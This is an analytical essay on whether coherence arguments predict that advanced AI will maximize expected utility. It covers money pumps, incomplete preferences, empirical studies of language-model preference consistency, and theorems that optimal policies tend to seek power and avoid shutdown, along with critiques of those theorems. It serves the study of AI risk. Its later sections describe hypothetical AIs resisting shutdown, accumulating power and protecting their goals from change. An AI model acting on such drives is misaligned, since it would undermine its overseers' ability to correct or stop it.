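An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose it prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and we set u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0. If it is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of coffee and a 30 percent chance of water, then u(tea) = 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding a million to each would lead to the same choices.

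The theorem attaches no penalty to violating an axiom. Money-pump arguments try to supply one.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a cent, and the agent accepts. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has what it started with, minus three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

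Violating independence also exposes an agent to a money pump, which Yudkowsky describes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is equivalent to facing the first only if a coin lands tails, so these preferences together violate independence. Suppose a switch, initially set to the $1 million, determines which option you get if the coin lands tails. Before the flip, you pay a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, you face the first choice and pay another cent to move it back.

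*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the simple three-trade pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence could refuse to start. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) addresses agents that look ahead. In one pump of this kind, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can take A immediately for a cent, or continue. If it continues, it can take B, or continue again to a free choice between C and A. Reasoning backwards, it knows that it would choose C at the last step, and would therefore take B at the middle step. So it pays the cent for A now, even though it could have had A for nothing by continuing twice. To avoid the loss, it would have to choose A over C at the last step, against its own preference.

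Some violations of transitivity are harder to exploit with a money pump. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument covers only cyclic preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefers A to C. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010 by replacing the three options with lotteries.

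There is no true money pump against an agent that violates continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes the nearest thing, an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. The agent gets a reduction in risk for its penny, so it isn't certain to lose, though the trade may look foolish.

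### The forecast

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He reasoned that a system able to foresee its own later modifications would want them to serve its present goals, and would therefore make those goals explicit. He expected a system to get around any barrier to self-improvement, for example by building other agents to do what it couldn't do itself.

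Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, doesn't need the agent to inspect itself. If an AI spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up where it began, its programmers may notice the waste and correct it, or reinforcement learning may favour behaviour that avoids it. Nobody has to aim at coherence in general. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. He predicts that people won't be able to foresee any specific, large violation by a highly optimized agent, because a violation simple enough for people to predict would also be easy enough to remove. He allows exceptions for violations that don't harm the agent, and for systems that become powerful through sheer computation without much optimization of how they think.

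Neither version follows from the axioms alone. The forecast also assumes that the agent has preferences about outcomes, that violating any of the axioms exposes it to losses, and that these losses are large enough for something to remove the violations. Predicting what an AI will do requires a further premise about which utility function it will end up with.

### Agents that can't rank everything

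The premise that every violation leads to losses is weakest for completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviewed the results that AI safety writers had cited for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The paper found no theorem that establishes this claim. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

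The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one state of the world to another, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from state A to state B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of states.

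An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between some options. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. With a preferential gap, you may still have no preference between them, even though you prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. You might therefore swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar.

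Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, you never had to make these trades. Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by following a rule that you never choose an option if you strictly prefer one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once you have given up the egg with the dollar, you keep the album. Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

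In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and argues in one chapter against resolute choice, the practice of sticking to an earlier plan. The objection is that a resolute agent's choices depend on the past. If you hold the album and someone offers you the egg, your preferences between the two are the same whether or not you once had the dollar. If past options shouldn't matter, Thornley's rule is irrational.

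Even if that defence is right about rationality, it gives the forecast little support. Penalizing waste in training creates no pressure to remove a rule that prevents waste and takes little computation to follow. The problem also extends beyond completeness, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, but doesn't develop the point.

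Another defence of the forecast is that gaps in an agent's preferences tend to fill in over time. Suppose an agent cares about speed and accuracy, has no exchange rate between them, and keeps what it has unless a trade is clearly better. It expects to be offered, with equal probability, either three units of speed for one of accuracy or three units of accuracy for one of speed. If it waits, it will refuse whichever offer comes. If it commits beforehand to accept either, it expects to gain one unit on each measure (half of 3 minus half of 1). By its own standards, the agent prefers to commit, and once it has, it trades as though it had an exchange rate.

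This argument needs an agent that can bind itself and that expects offers in both directions. If every offer trades away accuracy for speed, an agent that commits is sure to lose accuracy, and the gap stays open. Thornley's rule also narrows an agent's choices over time, because the agent must refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But the rule never forces a choice between the egg and the album, so that gap can last indefinitely. Gaps may well shrink in agents that trade often and plan ahead, but these arguments don't guarantee that they will close.

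### What a repair is worth

Cyclic preferences expose an agent to losses, but the losses may be too small to justify removing the cycle. Suppose an agent goes through the three-trade cycle ten times a year. At one cent a trade, it loses 30 cents a year. If removing the cycle would use $5 worth of computation or engineering time, the repair would take almost 17 years to pay for itself. If the agent expects to run for less time than that, it and its developers should leave the cycle alone.

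| Situation | Yearly loss | Average time for a $5 repair to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cycles a year at 1 cent a trade | $0.30 | About 17 years |
| Ten cycles a year at $50 a trade | $1,500 | A little over a day |
| An adversary runs the 1-cent cycle 1,000 times a day | $10,950 | 4 hours |
| A million copies, each losing 30 cents a year, share one repair | $300,000 | About 9 minutes |

The adversary makes a large difference, but Bales gives reasons to doubt that one will usually appear. It would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. It could also make money in ways that coherence doesn't prevent, such as lying to the agent or knowing more about the stock market. Developers might therefore protect the agent better by spending the same $5 on fraud detection.

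Bales also points to companies, which face strong competition and yet often let their boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards have kept this procedure, presumably because its benefits outweigh the harm from occasional cycles like this one. The example shows that a known inconsistency can persist under competition for a long time, although a board isn't an AI.

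Even if an agent loses money because its preferences are cyclic, it needn't make them coherent. It could instead adopt a rule against paying to return to something it recently gave up. This would stop the trader after two trades and might be far easier than working out which of the three preferences to change. The cycle would remain, and the agent might still act on it in situations that the rule doesn't cover.

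A larger example shows where repairs might stop. Suppose an agent has 1,000 separate inconsistencies. The worst costs it $100 a year, the second-worst $50, and the nth-worst $100/n. If each repair costs $5 and has to pay for itself within a year, the agent will repair the worst 20. That saves about $360 a year, but the other 980 together still cost about $389 a year, and none costs enough to justify a $5 repair. If repairs cost 50 cents, the agent will repair 200 and keep losing about $161 a year. It will repair all 1,000 only if the price drops to 10 cents.

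Yudkowsky's best reply is that a capable agent could notice the general pattern, as people have, and reorganize all its preferences at once instead of repairing them one at a time. In the example, a general repair that cost less than $749 would pay for itself within a year. But a general repair might be expensive. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail, so the agent would have to use a coarser picture of the world or an approximation. Bales adds that more detailed preferences are harder to keep consistent, and cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms.

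### When the agent does its own repairs

These calculations change if an AI also repairs faults that nobody has exploited yet, as Omohundro expected. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance each year of discovering the one-cent cycle and extracting $1,000 before the agent notices. That adds $10 to the agent's expected yearly loss, so a $5 repair pays for itself in about six months. An agent that expects to run for centuries, or that can edit itself almost for free, has reason to fix much smaller faults.

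But an agent with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to fix them. Any coherent replacement must lack at least one of its three preferences. Suppose the original agent prefers C to A, but the new version prefers A to C. The new version will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original regards as paying for something worse. Bales argues that an AI designing its successor would count this as a disadvantage. This is in tension with Omohundro's own prediction that AIs will protect their utility functions from change. An agent that doesn't yet have a utility function can only protect the preferences it has, including the inconsistent ones. It should be less resistant to filling a gap in its preferences, because that doesn't reverse any existing preference.

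*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, makes the more basic objection that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply any drive to become a maximizer. That drive has to come from the agent's estimate of what it would gain by becoming one, which depends on how well the agent can spot its own faults.

When developers modify an agent, the pressure toward coherence depends on what training measures. Training that scores final results will penalize an agent for cycling through the same options if the cycles occur during training and affect the score. It has no direct effect on cycles that first appear after release. Bales therefore suggests that an AI may approximate expected utility maximization mainly in situations like those it was trained on. Measurements are needed to determine whether language models become more coherent as they improve.

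### What a utility function would tell us

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that even if all this pressure did produce an agent that maximizes expected utility, that fact alone would tell us nothing about how the agent behaves. For any policy, let h be the history so far and a the next action. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximizes U. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes the utility function that rewards each twitch.

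The same trick works on a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana most at the first step, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time, even though its trades look like the result of cyclic preferences.

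Shah's construction depends on defining utility over whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depends only on the final state of the world, an agent that pays to return to its starting point has wasted its money. But the axioms don't determine what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that every history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Omohundro's conclusions about self-protection require the premise that an AI cares about future states of the world, and that premise needs a separate justification.

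A developer who rewards an AI for completed tasks will train out twitching and pointless circular trades, even if some utility function could rationalize them. This is consistent with Shah's argument, since he denied only that intelligence by itself implies goals and treated developers' habits as a separate matter. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still exerts some force toward goal-directedness. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that goal-directedness is inevitable, and training on outcomes would make the force stronger. The case for expecting goal-directed AI then depends largely on how people train these systems and only a little on the theorem.

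### Direction, strength and endpoint

The pressure that remains after these tests is to avoid losses that agents actually suffer or can foresee, as measured by their own preferences or by their training. Bales's weaker conclusion seems right that considerations of exploitation will probably bring advanced AI closer to expected utility maximization than it would otherwise be, but not necessarily very close. The pressure will be strong where losses are large, frequent and easy to prevent, and close to zero where they are small, rare or hypothetical.

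The arguments don't establish a single endpoint, even for an agent that can make repairs without giving anything up. An agent with permanent gaps in its preferences and a rule like Thornley's can avoid dominated strategies when it knows which choices it will face, and an agent that violates only continuity never faces a sure loss. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* raises the wider possibility that minds could grow into several different self-reinforcing forms, only one of which is the fixed-utility maximizer. To predict which form a particular system will approach, we would need to know which losses its training penalized and what the system had to give up to avoid them.

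## Whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable

If systems tend to become more coherent as they become more capable, we should already see this in language models, which have improved a lot in a few years. Of four studies since 2025 that looked for something like this trend, two found that stronger models choose more consistently, one found no steady relationship between coherence and model size, and one found that larger models' mistakes are sometimes more erratic. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "coherent" can mean at least three things.

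A model can be coherent in three ways. It has consistent preferences if its choices don't conflict, for example by forming cycles. It executes reliably if it does a task equally well each time and stays focused during a long one. It pursues one goal if its behaviour in many different situations serves the same end. A calculator executes reliably but has no preferences. An assistant that competently does whatever each user asks may prefer some tasks to others without having a goal that carries over between conversations. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it is coherent in all three ways.

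### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

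They then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two curves into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. A fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances to match some of the model's choices, and the test is whether they predict the rest.

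Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of the held-out choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

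Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function does not apply to the held-out test, because each outcome has one fixed utility curve that must predict comparisons not used in fitting. Random answers fail this test, so the result shows that the larger models have something like a ranking.

The study by Mazeika and colleagues provides less evidence about completeness. It used a model's average confidence as a proxy for completeness, but a model that can only write "A" or "B" cannot express a gap in its preferences. Finding a gap requires improving one option slightly and checking whether the choice changes, as in the example of the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar. The models also had nothing at stake, because they never received the options they chose.

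### When the model has to do what it chose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) dealt with the second problem by making 20 models perform the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and answered the one it picked. The set had 180 real questions from Quora and 20 that resembled what models write about when free to write about anything. In another experiment, a model chose between two professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and started work. The researchers cut the work off early to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

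The researchers compared each Quora question with nine others, which gives 2,400 possible triples per model, and counted how many triples formed a cycle. The logarithm of the share of triples that formed a cycle fell as models scored higher on a general index of capability (r = −0.67). Six other measures of capability, including release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82.

Some of these cycles come from a bias toward whichever option is listed first. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter shuffles the order, its choices are effectively random, and about a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. Several models showed this bias. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever GDPval task was listed first by odds of 257 to 1.

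When Wang and colleagues dropped the six models with the strongest position bias on Quora, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened to −0.43. A rank correlation that strong would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. On GDPval, the same filter left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

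Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered figures as more representative, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. This is a fair description of the choices, and a trader who controlled the order of the options could exploit them. The cause matters more for a forecast, because a model that stops favouring the first option may be no closer to having a single ranking of everything. Models that reason before answering also had less position bias on the Quora questions, on average equivalent to odds of about 1.7 to 1 rather than 3.8 to 1. Reasoning may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of capability.

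### Improving an option one step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran something close to the egg-and-dollar test. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turn statements from the *Utility Engineering* list into "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement in which a single feature goes from worst to best. For example, a recession might get milder at every step. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained.

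Each model compared all seven versions in a ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version A+ to A, it shouldn't choose B over A+. So as the ladder option improves, the model should never choose it less often. Pairing every ladder with every comparison statement gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model, and a model's score is the share of its curves that never fall.

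| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mini version beat the standard one in both columns, and the smallest version with reasoning beat the largest without it. Across all 16 model configurations, the average score was 59.5 percent, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 percent. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4 but not in every model family. GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent when it reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models might gain coherence from distillation, in which developers train them to imitate larger ones, but they didn't test this.

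The models picked the better version about 97 percent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder. The inconsistency appeared when they compared each step with something else.

A utility function can fit a model's choices very well even when those choices fail the ladder test. Suppose that, over seven steps, a model chooses the ladder option 5, 10, 30, 65, 90, 85 and 100 percent of the time. A utility function that rises with every step predicts the model's majority choice in all seven comparisons, so it is perfect by the accuracy measure in *Utility Engineering*. The model still fails the ladder test because the percentage dips from 90 to 85.

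Small failure rates also compound in the ladder test. If each of the six steps up a ladder independently had a 92 percent chance of going the right way, only 61 percent of curves would pass (0.92 to the sixth power), which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. The two papers may be describing much the same models, with one measuring how often a rough ranking predicts a choice and the other measuring how often a fine ranking holds across all six steps.

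The strict score has its own weakness, because a flat curve passes. A model that rejected the ladder option at every step would get full marks without responding to the improvements. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may partly explain its top score. The score may be too low, on the other hand, for GLM-4.5 Base, a model with pretraining only. It passed on 10.1 percent of curves, although a ladder's step number helped to predict its choices on 99 percent of ladders. The researchers scored it from its internal probabilities instead of its answers, so even a tiny dip would have counted as a failure.

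The failures matter more when the agent loses more from them. By the previous section's reasoning about repairs, an agent might never find it worthwhile to fix a preference reversal between two nearly equal options, because it loses little from the reversal.

### Repeated mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures at tasks instead of preferences. They typically ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and asked how much of its error repeated from run to run. Squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average:

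Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Both quantities in the second line are sums over all the test questions. A score of 0 means every error is the same each time, and a score near 1 means the errors are mostly scatter.

On a four-option question where A is correct, each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from (1, 0, 0, 0), so a wrong answer has an error of 2. A model that answers A in four runs out of ten and B in the other six has an average error of 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.48/1.2 = 0.4.

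| Answers in ten runs (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The second and third models are equally accurate, and the measure correctly rates the one with more scattered mistakes as more incoherent. But the best model in the table also scores as the most incoherent. Whenever a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses a different formula for error in its main results, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with this one.

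The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Because hard questions also lead to longer reasoning, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

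*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the models, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The hot mess paper has some evidence that length isn't the cause. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may mostly be a sign that the model is having difficulty. That would also fit with the fact that reasoning helped GPT-5.4 on the ladders.

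Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the increase noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal. A conventional optimization program moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, and the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict its next step. Each network then took many steps using its own predictions. Larger networks did better, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

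This experiment can't show how a network would come to pursue a wrong objective, because the program the network imitated had the right one. The researchers divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where the objective is faulty, the second part would come to dominate as the model's other errors go to zero.

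A made-up example shows how this could completely reverse the trend. Suppose a model of size N has a variance of 1/N and a squared bias of 1/N², and a faulty reward adds a fixed 0.001 to the squared bias. Variance's share of the error rises from about 50 percent at N = 1 to 94 percent at N = 30, and anyone who had measured only that far might expect it to approach 100 percent. It peaks soon afterwards, falls to 9 percent by N = 10,000, and approaches zero in the limit, where the model always does exactly what its developers rewarded.

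RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* also criticizes the measure, because it counts a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent, but a broken model that always gives the same answer as coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the first model would still be better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. In another reply to the post, a member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

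RobertM's other objection, which matters more for forecasting, is that consistent error can come from a lack of ability as well as from a disposition to do something else. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a misconception about chemistry and isn't pursuing a goal. Error-incoherence therefore measures how reliably a model executes a task and is only weak evidence about whether it has a goal.

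### From preferences to a goal

None of the four studies directly tested whether models pursue one goal. Mazeika and colleagues came closest by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, though Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6 percent of the time. Answering these questions also takes no effort, whereas an agent with a goal should be willing to work for it.

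*Do LLMs have desires*, a LessWrong post about research with Yujun Zhou, notes that consistent choices have led some people to infer that models have goals and even emotions. According to Wang and colleagues, that research tried to improve models' work by using their preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect. The models in Wang and colleagues' own experiments did act on their preferences. For example, they chose the shorter version of a tedious task more readily than the shorter version of a creative one. But the experimenters had offered them that choice, and did not test whether a model would make an effort to avoid tedium without being offered one.

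### Coherence as a training target

The forecasts in the previous section treated coherence as a by-product of agents or developers removing waste. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that developers now train for coherence directly. Their paper is mainly about welfare-like states that influence how models behave, and they expect these states to become more robust as models acquire steadier goals and personas.

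Jhaveri and colleagues describe several kinds of training that push models toward coherence. One rewards a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing, which should make it better at judging its own reliability. Another trains it to behave the same when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. Character training gives it a stable persona. Long tasks also encourage coherence, because an agent has to respond sensibly to setbacks. They acknowledge that current personas still drift during long conversations and that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones.

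This makes future models more likely to be coherent in the ways that developers reward, but they won't necessarily pursue one goal. A model that gives the same answer however a user words the question has more consistent preferences and executes tasks more reliably, but it may still take its goals from whoever is using it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using ladders like theirs as a source of reward. A model trained that way could learn to be consistent about the features the ladders vary and remain inconsistent about others.

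Direct training also makes the existing trends harder to interpret. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more of this training, so a correlation between capability and consistency could be partly or entirely due to the training.

### From a trend to a limit

Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from such measurements. He argues that scaling laws, the regular curves relating a model's error to its size, have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, so they should predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That is a good reason to take a well-measured curve seriously, but most of the trends here rest on a few dozen models at most, and the trend for the hardest questions is noisy.

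Even a trend without noise can be consistent with more than one limit. Suppose a fitted utility function mispredicts 20, 12 and 8 percent of choices in three successive generations of a model. Both 4 + 32/2ⁿ and 240/((n + 2)(n + 3)) fit these figures exactly. For the fourth generation they give 6 percent and 5.7 percent, a difference that an experiment could hardly detect. But the first formula levels off at 4 percent, so some inconsistency would always remain, while the second falls toward zero.

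Trends are more useful for predicting the next generation or two of models, and for refuting general claims. For example, the GPT-5.4 results show that a larger model isn't always more coherent than a smaller one from the same family, whatever happens in the limit.

How reliably AI systems execute tasks in ten years' time will also depend partly on whether people give them harder tasks as they improve. If the tasks stay fixed, today's hard questions will eventually become easy, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors on easy questions became less scattered as models grew larger. If people keep giving better models harder tasks, the models may always be working where their errors are most erratic.

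## Perfect optimization: optimal policies, power and flawed proxies

A perfectly optimized policy earns as much of the stated reward as any policy could. Some writers argue that such a policy would resist shutdown and gather power under most rewards. Others argue that any reward people can write down is only a proxy for what they want, and that optimizing a proxy hard enough will destroy the real goal. Both arguments rest on sound mathematics, but their implications for a trained system depend on which goals training tends to produce and how far the optimization goes.

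### Counting rewards on a small graph

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned Omohundro's informal argument about self-protection into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates the theorem with a simple game. An agent can either eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Whichever of the three it picks, it stays in that state forever.

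Suppose the agent cares so much about the distant future that only its final state matters. We can assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three final states in six ways.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Eat candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Eat candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six cases, and this holds for any three different rewards. If waiting led to 99 final states instead of two, it would be best in 99 percent of cases. Replacing the candy with a shutdown state turns this into an argument that staying switched on is best for most rewards.

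The share also depends on the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let c be the reward for candy, w the reward for the waiting state, and m the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. Waiting is better if

(1 − γ)w + γm > c

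Because c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below the left side equals the left side's average. The average of w is 1/2 and the average of m is 2/3, so the chance is 1/2 + γ/6. An agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) is equally likely to wait or eat the candy. The chance of waiting is 65 percent at γ = 0.9 and approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1. The limit is a good guide to nearby cases here because we know exactly how quickly the chance approaches it.

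Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get after leaving it, taken over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. With the evenly spread rewards above, the candy state has a power of 1/2 because the agent has no choices left. The waiting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads to states with more power on average.

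### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be evenly spread. It compares two actions that lead to separate parts of a graph, where one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other. If a reward function makes the smaller part better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger part better. So among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, the larger part is better at least as often as the smaller one, which is what "most" means in the theorem. A second version covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward, and implies that they tend to avoid a shutdown state if other final states are available.

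The theorem assumes an optimal policy, a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. It also counts every reassignment equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that rewards without bad power-seeking incentives may be hard to specify.

The tendency can reverse without the required copy. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* includes another graph in which one branch leaves the agent no further choices and the other leaves it one choice. When high rewards are more common than low ones, the branch with no further choices is optimal for about 91 percent of reward functions at one discount rate.

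The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards are attached to final states, most assignments of reward favour climbing down. But if they are attached to the first action, four fifths of the assignments favour another action, and the player dies. As with Shah's twitching robot, the conclusion about survival holds only if the agent's rewards depend on where it ends up.

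In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows that the count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, if we split the candy state in the candy game into eight flavours, eight of the ten final states would be candy, and 80 percent of reward assignments would favour eating it immediately.

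One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the flavours are much alike, but only by dropping the assumption that every assignment of rewards is equally plausible. The original argument about shutdown depends on that assumption too, so Thorstad's objection seems to rule out reading the shares as probabilities. But if an agent wants something it can get only by staying switched on, it still has a reason to avoid shutdown.

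### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Avoiding shutdown is very different from taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but write that they don't yet formally understand when this happens. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, so it would also be useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

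Thorstad argues that an AI would have to do much more than find power useful to cause a catastrophe. Most people could use more money, but they wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI might value having options without being willing to disempower humanity to keep them.

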